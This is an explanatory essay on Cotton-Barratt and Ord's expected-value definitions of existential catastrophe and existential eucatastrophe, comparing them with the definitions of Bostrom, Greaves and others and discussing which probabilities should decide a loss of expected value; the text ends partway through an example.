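# Cotton-Barratt and Ord's expected-value definition of existential catastrophe and existential eucatastrophe

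## Why did Cotton-Barratt and Ord replace Bostrom's definition, and with what?

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that ruins humanity's long-term future. The usual example is an asteroid strike that kills everyone. An existential risk is the chance that such an event occurs, so the risk can be real even if the asteroid never comes. Defining the risk therefore requires defining the catastrophe. Extinction clearly counts, but it is harder to classify events that people might survive but that would leave them and all later generations with very little to look forward to.

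In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a four-page technical report published in January 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute compared two existing definitions of existential catastrophe. One was based on extinction, and the other came from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the concept of existential risk. Cotton-Barratt and Ord then proposed a third, based on expected value.

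The expected value of an uncertain prospect is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose humanity has a 60% chance of a flourishing future worth 100 on some scale, and every other future is worth 0. The expected value of humanity's future is then 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60. This number measures how good humanity's prospects are before anyone knows which future will come about, even though none of the possible futures is worth 60.

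### Extinction as the dividing line

Under definition (i), an existential catastrophe is any event "which causes the end of existence of our descendants". Cotton-Barratt and Ord liked its simplicity, and the word "descendants" avoids a familiar problem with defining existential catastrophe as the end of the human species. Later that month, in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres (2015) imagined *Homo sapiens* evolving over millions of years into a wiser, fitter and more altruistic species. That would be a catastrophe under the species definition but not under definition (i), because the new species would be our descendants.

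Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, also pointed out that definition (i) lacks the word "premature", though one could easily add it. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the concern is *premature* extinction.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's own objection is that definition (i) can place the catastrophe too late. In their Example A, a totalitarian regime takes control of the earth, uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, and leaves no chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until ash from a supervolcano makes agriculture impossible for decades and no humans survive. By definition (i), the existential catastrophe is the eruption. But the worst of the damage came much earlier. Once the regime had locked itself in, something was eventually going to wipe out humanity, so Cotton-Barratt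 and Ord wanted to be able to call the takeover the catastrophe. Anyone who wanted to save humanity's future would have had to act before the takeover, because stopping the eruption would have preserved the regime.

A defender of definition (i) could answer that the takeover did cause the extinction, since a freer civilisation might have stored food and lived through the ash. That reply may work for this story, but it fails in other cases. One that Greaves lists is extreme climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction forward. Far fewer people would ever live, but under a definition based on early extinction, no catastrophe would have occurred at any date.

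### Bostrom's wording and the slight chance of escape

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out intelligent life from Earth before its time or to cause "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Cotton-Barratt and Ord discuss this version as definition (ii). As Greaves notes, it strictly speaking defines the risk and not the catastrophe, but it implies that the catastrophe is the extinction or the destruction of potential itself.

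Definition (ii) correctly classifies the takeover in Example A as the catastrophe, because the takeover permanently and drastically destroyed humanity's potential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord then changed one detail for Example B. A totalitarian regime again takes control of the earth, but humanity has a slight chance of one day escaping.

Bostrom's definition makes it hard to say whether this takeover is an existential catastrophe. If we say no because humanity might still recover its potential, the term leaves out an event that people have the same reasons to prevent as they have for the events it covers, since a slim hope of escape hardly makes the regime less worth avoiding. If we say yes, we could turn out to be wrong. Humanity might escape against the odds after three centuries and go on to flourish, and then the loss would not have been permanent, so by Bostrom's wording no existential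 catastrophe would ever have taken place. If we wait to answer until the outcome is known, nobody living under the regime can tell whether an existential catastrophe has happened to them.

Torres objected to the word "permanent" for a different reason. If civilisation were crippled for millions or even billions of years and then recovered, Bostrom's definition would exclude the case because the damage did not last forever. Cotton-Barratt and Ord were concerned instead with cases where recovery is possible but improbable. Both objections arise because "permanent" is all-or-nothing, while the delay before recovery and the probability of recovery are matters of degree.

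Cotton-Barratt and Ord's diagnosis was that "potential isn't binary". The takeover in Example B curtails humanity's potential without eliminating it. One might protest that Bostrom's "drastic" already allows for degrees, and it does allow for degrees in the size of a loss. It doesn't help with a loss that will probably, but not certainly, last. (Later writers, Ord among them, tried to give "potential" a more exact meaning.)

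### Expected value in place of potential

Cotton-Barratt and Ord replaced potential with expected value, which can shrink by any amount. Under their definition (iii), an existential catastrophe is any "event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value".

Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave no figures for Example B, but some are easy to supply. Before the takeover humanity has its 60% chance of a future worth 100, so expected value stands at 60. The regime leaves a 5% chance of regaining those prospects, and every future without an escape is worth 0. Expected value therefore falls to 0.05 × 60 = 3. The takeover has cost 57 points out of 60, which is 95%, a large fraction on anyone's reading. Decades later the rulers find the last gap in their surveillance and close it. Expected value drops from 3 to 0, and humanity has lost all that remained. Cotton-Barratt and Ord counted this as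 a second existential catastrophe. (Had humanity escaped instead, expected value would have climbed back to 60, a kind of gain for which they coined a separate term.)

On this definition, whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe no longer depends on how things turn out. It was one because it damaged humanity's prospects, even if humanity escaped by luck three centuries later. The better the odds of escape, the smaller the loss in expected value. A regime that left a 90% chance of regaining the old prospects would lower expected value only from 60 to 54, and few people would call that existential.

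The definition still gives the right result for Example A, with one complication. If life under the regime is worth nothing, the takeover reduces expected value to 0 and the eruption removes nothing further. But if those lives are worth a little, and one point of expected value remains when the volcano erupts, the eruption destroys all of it. The eruption is then also an existential catastrophe under definition (iii), because the definition measures each loss against the expected value left just before it. In Example B, the takeover removes 57 points and closing the last gap removes only 3, but both events qualify. This seems reasonable for the people alive at the time, since those 3 points are all they have. Comparing the harm done by the two events also requires the absolute figures.

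Some early readers doubted that an average was the right tool. One commenter, in the LessWrong discussion that followed the announcement of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, worried about outcomes that are very unlikely and very good. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a future worth 1,000,000, and otherwise the future is worth 100. The expected value is about 1,100. An event that removes the slim chance, leaving a future worth 100 for certain, reduces the expected value by about 91%. The commenter was not sure that such an event should be called a catastrophe. The reply was that Bostrom had this kind of case in mind. A small chance of settling the galaxy and beyond accounts for much of the expected value of humanity's future, and losing that chance would be a catastrophe even if billions of people went on living good lives. That position is consistent, but it is a lot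 to accept, because in 999 cases out of 1,000 the event makes no difference to how things go.

Several readers in that discussion quoted definition (iii) as "the loss of most expected value", but the institute's stored copy of the report and Greaves's quotation from it both have "a large fraction" instead of "most". Cotton-Barratt and Ord probably revised the sentence soon after releasing the report. Their discussion of Example B still fits the older wording, since it describes humanity losing "most of the expected value" at the takeover and then most of the remainder.

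The change from "most" to "a large fraction" matters for losses of less than half. An event that cut expected value from 60 to 36 would destroy 40% of it, which is not "most". A second 40% loss would reduce it to 21.6. Together the two events would destroy 64% of the original expected value, but neither would be an existential catastrophe under the older wording. "A large fraction" could include both, though it leaves the threshold unstated. Greaves welcomes this vagueness because she considers the concept of existential catastrophe vague in the same way. She suggests that one might set the threshold at 90%, but that 50%, which amounts to the older wording, would also be reasonable.

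### Whose values count?

Applying definition (iii) requires probabilities and a standard of value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind, which creates its own difficulties. They deliberately left the standard of value open. They described value as "whatever it is we care about and want in the world" and compared it to Bostrom's phrase "desirable future development", which also leaves open what counts as desirable. A utilitarian can use happiness as the standard, and others can use knowledge or justice.

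One LessWrong commenter thought the expected-value definition merely moved the problem to the word "value", which people interpret very differently. If the story of Jesus were proved to be a hoax, the commenter argued, Christians would have to count the discovery as an existential catastrophe, and other people would not. On this reading, existential catastrophe becomes subjective, whereas extinction, for all its faults as a criterion, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Another reader suspected that the definition relied on something close to utilitarianism.

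Cotton-Barratt and Ord's side replied that what counts as an existential catastrophe does depend on one's moral framework, that this "seems appropriate", and that the definition is not tied to any particular framework. They also conceded that the extinction definition avoids the issue entirely, and counted this in that definition's favour.

The example about Christianity is weaker than the complaint behind it. As another commenter noted, the discovery would not destroy any value. If the faith is false, eternal life was never on offer, so believers who learn this are correcting their estimate of a future that is no worse than before. A better example, raised later in the same discussion, is a future in which all remaining humans hold values dramatically different from one's own. They may be quite content with that future, but judged by one's present values, most of the expected value is gone.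 People with the two sets of values could agree on every fact about what happened and still disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom's definition also depends on values. Torres contrasted the transhumanist, who thinks humanity fulfils its potential by becoming something more than human, with the anarcho-primitivist, who thinks it does so by going back to hunting and gathering. A permanent collapse of industrial civilisation would destroy humanity's potential on the transhumanist's view but might look like progress to the primitivist. Torres saw no "facts of the matter" that could settle the dispute. This supports Cotton-Barratt and Ord's claim that "value" has the same role in their definition as "desirable" had in Bostrom's. If dependence on values is a fault, they inherited it, and their wording at least makes it explicit.

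Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, made a political version of this complaint. They argue that the dominant approach to studying existential risk defines it by the loss of very large quantities of value, and that this definition rests on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions (longtermism is roughly the view that effects on the far future matter enormously). Most people do not hold these values, they say, so the approach is undemocratic in a field that often speaks of humanity as a whole. The charge doesn't quite apply to the text of definition (iii), which contains no such assumptions, but it does apply to the word "we". Somebody has to decide what "we care about" before the definition can be used to classify events, and if a small group of like-minded researchers decides, the results will be partisan even if the definition is neutral.

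Limiting the definition to human extinction would remove only part of the disagreement. Whether humanity has died out is a question of fact, but people could still disagree about whether its extinction would be a catastrophe. Greaves mentions people who think early human extinction would be good on balance because of what humans do to other species.

### When to say "extinction risk"

Cotton-Barratt and Ord intended definition (iii) for unusual scenarios, such as the regime with a slight chance of escape, where the simpler definitions give the wrong answer or no clear answer. They observed that all the definitions often agree on whether something is an existential risk. They also advised people to say "extinction risk" wherever it will do, because everyone understands that term, while "existential risk" is jargon.

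Many people already used the two terms as if they meant the same thing. Torres remarked in 2015 that writers more often used "existential risk" for scenarios in which the species dies out, and cited the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which described a threat to "the existence of our entire species". Usage was still inconsistent in 2025, when *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* gave examples from the debate over artificial intelligence. The entrepreneur Aidan Gomez, for instance, used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. The paper proposes understanding existential risk primarily as the risk of human extinction.

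Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommended a different solution, which was to keep both terms and use the plainer one when it fits. Giving the wider term the narrower meaning would leave the takeover in Example B without a name. Greaves has some sympathy with people who find "existential" an odd word for events that need not end anyone's existence. She responds that the wider concept should ideally have a different name, but that it would need a definition under any name.

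## What are existential eucatastrophe and existential hope?

If humanity escapes from the regime in Example B, expected value rises from 3 back to 60. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this kind of event an existential eucatastrophe, which they define (in definition iv) as an event that "causes there to be much more expected value after the event than before". They call the chance of such an event existential hope, or "upside risk on a large scale".

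J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden turn for the better that often comes at the end of a fairy tale. The word joins the Greek *eu-*, meaning "good", to "catastrophe" in its classical sense of a sudden turn.

Definition (iv) requires only a large rise in expected value, whatever its level beforehand. So escaping from the regime is a eucatastrophe, even though it leaves humanity no better off than it was before the takeover.

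### The origin of life and the great filter

Cotton-Barratt and Ord took their other examples from the history of life. They thought the world had probably already seen at least one existential eucatastrophe, the origin of life, which may have greatly increased the expected value of the planet's future. Multicellular life and intelligence may also qualify, to the extent that they were not inevitable.

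That proviso matters a great deal, because life's appearance raises expected value more if it was unlikely. Suppose all of a planet's value depends on life arising there. Life's appearance would then raise the planet's expected value by about 1% if it had a 99% chance of arising, and a millionfold if the chance was one in a million.

More generally, Cotton-Barratt and Ord counted passing any "great filter" as an existential eucatastrophe. The term comes from the economist Robin Hanson's *The Great Filter* (1998). Hanson noted that our descendants seem to have a reasonable chance of spreading through the galaxy within a million years, and that they would visibly alter the places they settled. Yet nobody has seen a star or planet that looks altered in this way. He concluded that something on the path from dead matter to an expanding civilisation must be extremely improbable. He listed nine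 steps on this path: a suitable star system, self-reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present state, and an explosion of colonisation. Hanson used "the Great Filter" for the whole barrier, however many improbable steps it contains, while Cotton-Barratt and Ord applied the phrase to single steps.

It is hard to tell which of the past steps were improbable. Life appeared fairly early in Earth's history, but this is weak evidence about whether its origin was nearly inevitable or a eucatastrophe on an enormous scale. Hanson showed why by imagining someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The easiest lock takes 0.01 hours on average and each of the others takes ten times as long as the one before, so the hardest takes 100 hours. The attempt nearly always fails. But in the rare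 cases when all five locks open within the hour, the last two take about 0.24 hours each on average, although one is ten times harder than the other. We are in a similar position, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where every step leading to intelligence succeeded.

Hanson therefore warned that the easier the past steps were, the more of the filter must lie ahead, and the worse humanity's chances are. If the past steps were easy, the largest eucatastrophe is still to come, but humanity will probably never reach it.

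### Why a missed opportunity needs its own word

Bostrom's definition can already cover missed opportunities. It compares humanity with the best future humanity could reach, so failing to achieve a eucatastrophe counts as a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord acknowledged this and said that their advice to seek eucatastrophes was in some ways not new.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue for a separate word because "we think more naturally in terms of events than non-events". If life could arise on a planet but never does, Bostrom's approach counts this as an existential catastrophe lasting billions of years, even though nothing ever happens. They found it much clearer to say that the planet failed to achieve a eucatastrophe.

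### How likely can a large gain be?

Neither Cotton-Barratt and Ord nor Greaves set a limit on how probable a eucatastrophe can be. But a limit follows if we assume that no possible future has negative value and that today's expected value, E, already averages over everything that may happen, including the eucatastrophe.

Suppose an event has probability p and would multiply expected value by k. Then

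E = p × kE + (1 − p) × (expected value if the event doesn't occur).

The last term cannot be negative, so E is at least p × kE, and p is at most 1/k. An event that doubles expected value can have a probability of at most 50%, and one that multiplies it by ten can have a probability of at most 10%. Escaping the regime in Example B multiplies expected value by 20 and has a probability of 5%, which is exactly the limit because every future without an escape has zero value.

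The same arithmetic applies to survival alone. Suppose humanity faces a 90% chance of losing everything and will have a future worth 60 if it gets through. The expected value is 6 during the danger and 60 afterwards. Surviving therefore increases expected value tenfold, which makes it an existential eucatastrophe by definition (iv), even if humanity has gained no new technology or wisdom.

So more existential hope is not always better. If people unexpectedly found a way to cut the danger from 90% to 10%, expected value would jump from 6 to 54, which would be a eucatastrophe. Surviving the remaining danger would then add only 6 points. The chance of a large gain later would have shrunk because people had already secured most of that gain.

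The limit fails if some futures are worse than nothing. If the future is equally likely to be worth 100 or −90, its expected value is 5, so the good outcome has a 50% probability and would raise expected value twentyfold. The limit can also fail if today's probabilities leave out something nobody has thought of.

### Greaves's version and the overlap with risk

Greaves adapted the idea, defining an existential eucatastrophe as an event that raises the expected value of humanity's future by an amount "comparable to or greater than" its existing expected value. If that value starts at 60, it must rise to roughly 120 or more. She also mentioned a stricter version, which she credited to Ord, in which the increase must be "many times" the existing value, and left open which version would be more fruitful. The choice affects how likely a eucatastrophe can be. Under the assumptions above, a doubling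 can have a probability of up to 50%, while an increase of ten times the existing value would bring the total to eleven times that value, which has a probability of at most 9%.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord used the concept to contrast people who avert specific threats, and so reduce existential risk, with people who want the world to be "robustly well-prepared" for whatever comes, and so increase existential hope. Greaves found the connection between preparation and eucatastrophe unclear because, if what comes is more danger, preparing for it is just a general way of reducing existential risk.

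Some of the first examples support her. When announcing the definitions on LessWrong, Cotton-Barratt classed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as an organisation trying to increase existential hope. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause?*, proposed governance with a longer-term focus as something to hope for, but added that such governance, once in place, might be beneficial because it lowered existential risk. A partial defence in the LessWrong discussion is that concentrating on risks may lead people to consider only strategies that tackle each risk directly, when they would do better to aim for a "positive intermediate state" from which the future looks much safer. That is a reason to plan differently, but the resulting plan may still work by reducing risk.

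Greaves used a simple model to show how closely reducing existential risk and increasing existential hope can coincide. Let S be a proposition that would make the future much better if true, though even a future without S would be much better than extinction. For illustration, suppose the future is worth 100 with S, 10 without it, and 0 if humanity goes extinct. If S has a probability of 50%, expected value is 55. It would rise to 100 if S were true and fall to 10 if S were false, a change of 45 points either way, or about 82% of the existing expected value. On Greaves's wording, S then counts as an existential eucatastrophe and not-S as an existential catastrophe. Raising the probability of S from 50% to 60% would therefore both increase existential hope and reduce existential risk.

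There can be existential risk without existential hope, or the reverse, when one outcome is already close to certain. If S has a probability of 99%, expected value is 99.1. S would add less than one point, but not-S would destroy about 90% of expected value, so a catastrophe is possible but a eucatastrophe is not. If S has a probability of 1%, expected value is 10.9. S would raise it about ninefold, while not-S would lower it by only 8%, so the only large change possible is a eucatastrophe.

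A eucatastrophe also need not have a matching catastrophe, or the reverse, because both are events and the failure of something to happen may not be one. For example, the founding of the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet would be an event and could be a eucatastrophe. If humanity never founded one, that would not naturally be called an event, so it need not be a catastrophe, although something that made settlement far less likely could be.

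Greaves's model has only two outcomes, but in a model with three, a single act can increase both existential risk and existential hope. One LessWrong commenter imagined that an alien craft had passed the solar system and humanity had ten years to call it back. The aliens might destroy the Earth or raise humanity to their own level of civilisation. Sending a message would increase the chances of both an existential catastrophe and an existential eucatastrophe, while staying silent would keep both low.

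It is less clear whether people can do much to bring about a eucatastrophe. Greaves listed the settlement of space, human enhancement and "friendly" advanced AI as possible future examples, but left open how far anyone could effectively promote such events. A LessWrong commenter doubted that any were left to promote, since it is hard to see what could add much more value if a civilisation that survives will eventually develop every important technology and spread through space anyway. Cotton-Barratt had a similar reservation when users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, suggested whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human mind on a computer) and automating the work needed for everyone to live comfortably. Both might be enormously valuable in the medium term, but Cotton-Barratt wasn't sure how they would affect long-term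 expected value, since humanity would probably develop them eventually.

### The trouble with the names

That exchange came from the discussion of Cotton-Barratt's forum post of 10 January 2015. Several readers there were more interested in the vocabulary. The first objection was that "existential hope" sounds like the opposite of existential despair, but is supposed to mean the opposite of existential risk. Another reader had always thought "existential risk" sounded like a concept from existentialism, and would have preferred "astronomical risks" and "astronomical benefits" if the field could start over.

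Cotton-Barratt hadn't noticed the problem with "hope", but didn't think it was serious enough to abandon the term. English has no ordinary word for the chance of a good thing. Earlier drafts had used only "existential eucatastrophe", until someone pointed out that the word was obscure and that most people would see "catastrophe" in it and assume it meant something bad. One reader proposed "existential dream". Cotton-Barratt liked its connotations, but replied that a counterpart to risk must be something one can increase or decrease, and a dream doesn't sound like that. Cotton-Barratt admitted that "dream" would at least be easier to understand as a substitute for "eucatastrophe". Readers also suggested "existential reward" and "existential opportunity", while "profit" and "gain" sounded too commercial.

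Later usage supported the objection about despair. Singler (2019), in *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism*, paired the two phrases to describe emotions that people in those movements express about the end of the world.

### From a probability to a vision

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit founded in 1986 to promote emerging technologies, has done the most to spread the phrase "existential hope". Its president, Allison Duettmann, launched the website existentialhope.com in 2018. According to Moore (2018), the site invited people to picture good futures in detail and work out how to reach them, in the hope of making those futures more likely.

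In *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)* (2018), Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Cotton-Barratt and Ord, used "existential hope" in two senses. He first connected it to the possibility that existential eucatastrophes will occur, or that people can make them happen. But he also wrote that "hope is a mental state", an antidote to despair, and wished his readers a hopeful disposition for the coming year. How hopeful a person feels need not match how likely they think a eucatastrophe is.

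When Foresight Institute relaunched the site, it kept the formal definition. *Re-launching Existentialhope.com* quoted definition (iv), but said that "eucatastrophe" basically means "good surprise". Foresight also complained that the word sounds like "catastrophe" pronounced oddly, and offered 0.15 ether, a cryptocurrency, for a better one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord agreed that there was room for improvement. The newsletter's example of a hopeful event came from Foresight's co-founder, Christine Peterson, who imagined vets reviving a dog after cryopreservation. That might be a turning point for human longevity, but Foresight gave no reason to think that it would multiply the expected value of humanity's future.

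At Foresight's Existential Hope Day in February 2023, where Ord and Hanson spoke, participants wrote "existential hope scenarios". *Existential Hope Day 2023* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2023) includes one scenario in which families live in space habitats and another in which flying e-bikes cross the countryside. The scenarios describe good societies and some of the obstacles to reaching them, but give no estimate of how probable they are or how much any event would raise expected value.

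In *Existential Hope and Existential Risk*, Foresight staff members Skoglund and Erkers (2023) called the institute's use of "existential hope" "much broader" than Cotton-Barratt and Ord seem to have intended. The post was personal, but Erkers runs the institute's Existential Hope programme, so the description is an informed one. At the time, Foresight's website described existential hope as "a way of looking at the future". It still defined a eucatastrophe by a large rise in expected value, but set no threshold and gave safe fusion energy and cryopreservation as possible examples.

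The Existential Hope programme's newsletter has since moved further from the original meaning. Existential Hope's *What if the future could actually be good?* describes existential hope as "the belief that we can build a future" in which humanity flourishes. The programme now runs a podcast and supports seven fellows a year. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2026) announced a recommended grant of $485,000 to expand the programme and create "compelling, actionable visions". At Foresight, then, the phrase now mostly refers to hopeful visions of the future and the attitude behind them.

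Such visions might still increase existential hope in the 2015 sense if they led people to bring about a eucatastrophe. But a vision describes a good future, while a eucatastrophe is an event that makes good futures much more likely. If a wonderful future had been nearly certain all along, humanity could reach it without any eucatastrophe. In 2026, Existential Hope offered $10,000 for the best meme or other short piece about "a grounded, positive future". Its suggested themes included global cooperation, humanity overcoming a big risk, and technologies that radically improve life. Overcoming a big risk is the closest of these to definition (iv), since surviving a large enough danger multiplies expected value whether or not anyone has imagined what comes afterwards.

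## Whose probabilities decide whether expected value has been lost?

The takeover in Example B lowers expected value from 60 to 3 because it cuts the chance of a flourishing future from 60% to 3%. But people can disagree about such chances and revise them when they learn something new. If expected value simply follows people's beliefs, it can collapse just because somebody received bad news.

In the LessWrong discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report, one commenter gave the example of a comet. People at first think it unlikely that a comet will hit the Earth and wipe out most of humanity, but then they find one on a collision course, and the impact is nearly certain unless they act. If the probabilities describe what people know, expected value drops sharply when they find the comet, so the discovery is itself an existential catastrophe and something to avoid. Another commenter pointed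 out that this seems to lead to the absurd advice that people should keep expected value high by not looking into existential risks.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, raised the same difficulty with an example that involves no danger, in which someone learns that the universe is much smaller than they thought. Suppose they had given even odds to a large universe, where humanity's future would be worth 1,000, and a small one, where it would be worth 10. The expected value was 505, and the discovery cuts it to 10, a loss of 98%. But the universe was always that size, so this person, like the believers who find out that their faith is false, has corrected an estimate without losing anything they had.

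### Objective probabilities and the well-informed outsider

Cotton-Barratt and Ord anticipated the problem in one short sentence of their report: "Here we are thinking of objective probabilities." They added that Bostrom's "potential" requires similar assumptions. On LessWrong, Cotton-Barratt explained that they had specified objective probabilities so that discovering an existing threat would not count as a catastrophe. If a comet is on course to hit Earth before anyone sees it, the objective probability of an impact is already high, and finding the comet doesn't raise it.

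Cotton-Barratt called the question of what an objective probability is a tricky problem with a large literature, and didn't want to tie the expected-value definition to any one answer. Cotton-Barratt personally suggested taking something like an average of the subjective probabilities of many hypothetical observers. One commenter called this "GIGO" (garbage in, garbage out) and couldn't see how averaging the opinions of imaginary people would produce anything objective. Cotton-Barratt replied that one would need an objective measure over possible observers, meaning a rule for how much each of them counts, and admitted not having worked on the account enough to be happy with it. For defining existential risk, it might be better to drop the word "objective" and imagine an outsider who is "well-informed but not perfectly informed".

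The outsider has to know about the comet but not whether humanity will manage to deflect it. If the outsider hasn't heard of the comet, they will be as shocked as everyone else, and the objection returns. An outsider who knows everything, including how history ends, has no use for expected value, because only one future is left to average over. Cotton-Barratt gave no rule for deciding what the outsider should know, and in less tidy cases the answer isn't obvious.

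Well-informed outsiders might also disagree with each other. A forum post, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, argues that comets and asteroids are easy cases because measurements of their orbits force reasonable observers towards the same figure. For an unprecedented catastrophe (the post's main example is artificial intelligence), a gloomy outlook and a hopeful one may fit everything seen so far equally well. If one observer starts out 90% confident in the gloomy outlook and another 10% confident, such evidence won't move either of them, and their average depends entirely on how much weight each gets. The post exaggerates when it claims that even a thousand quiet years would change nothing, since a gloomy outlook on which disaster is likely every year would lose credibility with each quiet year. But where the outlooks do fit the evidence equally well, imagining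 an outsider doesn't tell us which probabilities to use.

### Why physics cannot supply them

Greaves considers using microphysical chances, which are the probabilities that the true theory of microphysics assigns, given the exact physical state of the world at a time. These probabilities would be objective, but physics may be deterministic. If it is, the exact state of the world at any time fixes everything that follows, so the future that will actually happen has a probability of 1 at every moment.

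If the actual future had a probability of 1 all along, expected value would always equal the value of that future. If humanity is going to fall under a permanent tyranny, for example, that future would already have had a probability of 1 in the Stone Age. The takeover would change no probabilities, so it would not reduce expected value or count as an existential catastrophe, and the same would be true of any other event.

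Beliefs may be enough to determine whether something is an existential *risk*. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom recalled that before the first atomic bomb test, some people feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counted it as an existential risk at the time, because people then had to give it some probability. That was a probability that a catastrophe would occur. The definition of a catastrophe also uses probabilities, to determine how much expected value an event destroys, and one can accept subjective probabilities for the risk but want a less subjective kind for the definition. The bomb example doesn't settle which kind the definition needs, because igniting the atmosphere would clearly have been a catastrophe with either kind.

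### What it means to "bring about" a loss

Greaves's own proposal uses evidential probabilities, meaning how likely a claim is on the evidence that a given person has at a given time. This can differ from the person's actual confidence, since people misjudge their evidence. The proposal helps with a problem Carlsmith raised, that ordinary subjective probabilities lead to odd statements such as "I'm 50% confident that I'm over 90% confident". He thought one would want a better standard, perhaps what one would believe after six months of thought, but left the issue unresolved. On Greaves's view, there is a fact about what the evidence supports even if nobody has worked it out.

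But evidence changes, so the comet is still a problem. Greaves solves it by distinguishing several senses in which an event might "bring about" a loss of expected value.

The definition might mean that the event causes the evaluator's probabilities to change over time. But human extinction, the clearest existential catastrophe, wouldn't qualify, because it kills the evaluator rather than making her more pessimistic. And if people discover years after a takeover that the regime is permanent, their probabilities change at the discovery, so the definition would count the discovery as the catastrophe instead of the takeover. If the probabilities are subjective, even a tingle in someone's little finger could be an existential catastrophe, if it made them despair of humanity's future.

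So Greaves turns to calculations that don't require anyone's beliefs to change. The evaluator starts with their present probabilities, supposes that the event occurs, and calculates the new expected value. They can suppose this by conditioning or by counterfactual imaging. Conditioning updates the probabilities as one would on learning that the event had occurred. Counterfactual imaging shifts them to what would be the case if the event occurred, counting only what the event would cause.

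### Secret Lock-in

Greaves compares conditioning and imaging in a case called Secret Lock-in. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. A resistance forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. In fact, powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. What should we say if the public later finds out?

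Greaves gives no figures, so suppose that the future is worth 50 if the regime can fall and 0 if it is locked in. The probability of lock-in is 10% on the public's evidence, so the expected value is 0.9 × 50 = 45. Suppose also that convincing evidence of lock-in has a 50% chance of emerging if the regime is locked in and a 0.1% chance if it can fall.

Conditioning on the appearance of such evidence gives

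P(lock-in | evidence) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.98.

Expected value falls from 45 to about 0.9, so on this version the discovery is an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks one could accept that result, since it needn't lead anyone to waste effort on preventing the discovery. An investigation has about a 5% chance of turning up the evidence and leaving expected value at 0.9. Otherwise, the public has grounds for slightly more hope, and expected value rises to about 47.4. The probability-weighted average is still 45, so refusing to investigate would preserve no expected value. This answers the LessWrong commenter's worry even if bad news does count as a catastrophe.

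Still, Greaves would rather say that the discovery is evidence of a catastrophe but not itself a catastrophe, and imaging gives that result. Under imaging, we consider how each possible world in which the evidence never appears would be if it did appear. Finding evidence of a lock-in doesn't cause one, so a locked-in regime would still be locked in, and a regime that can fall could still fall, though people would then have found misleading evidence. Lock-in therefore keeps its probability of 10%, expected value stays at 45, and the discovery is not a catastrophe.

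Greaves calls it crucially misleading to think that if people found such evidence, the regime probably *would* be locked in, because this reasons backwards from the evidence to its cause. Philosophers call such conditionals "backtracking", and counterfactual imaging excludes them. The event must be finding convincing evidence, not "discovering" a lock-in in the strict sense. Nobody can discover a lock-in that doesn't exist, so supposing a discovery would also mean supposing the lock-in.

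Imaging treats the earlier examples in the same way. Learning that the universe is small doesn't shrink it, so the news doesn't lower expected value. Finding the comet may raise expected value, because people who know about it can try to deflect it. If news has harmful effects, imaging includes those too. Suppose false evidence of a lock-in would demoralise the resistance so much that a future worth 50 became worth 20. Expected value under imaging would then fall to 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the appearance of the evidence might qualify as a catastrophe after all, because of its effects.

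Greaves borrowed this treatment from the debate over Newcomb's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the problem as a choice between taking only a closed box and also taking an open box that contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Conditioning favours taking only the closed box, because that choice is good evidence that the million is there, while imaging favours taking both, because your choice can't change what is already inside.

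Imaging still gives an odd result in Secret Lock-in, because the loss of expected value depends on how the same takeover is described. Suppose expected value was 60 beforehand. Imaging on "a permanent dictatorship takes over" reduces it to 0, which is plainly an existential catastrophe. But imaging on "a dictatorship takes over", when the evidence gives such a regime only a 10% chance of being permanent, reduces it to 45, a loss of a quarter. To get the result Greaves wants, one has to include the lock-in in the description, although the people living through the takeover don't know that the dictatorship is permanent.

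### Chances from a higher-level theory

Greaves's alternative avoids that oddity by returning to objective chances but taking them from a much higher-level theory than microphysics. For example, a fair coin seems to have a 50% chance of landing heads even if the exact motion of every particle settles the result in advance. Greaves suggests that theories of politics might likewise assign an objective chance to nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis. President Kennedy put the chance at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

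Philosophers disagree about whether such chances are real. The orthodox view, according to List and Pivato's *Emergent Chance* (2015), is that probability in a deterministic world only reflects somebody's ignorance. Glynn's *Deterministic Chance* (2010), which Greaves cites, argues against this view. List and Pivato also argue against it, using a small mathematical model in which the state of a system is a number between 0 and 1. At each step, the new number is twice the old number's distance from 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. The system is deterministic, so from 1/7 it must go to 2/7, 4/7, 6/7, 2/7 and so on.

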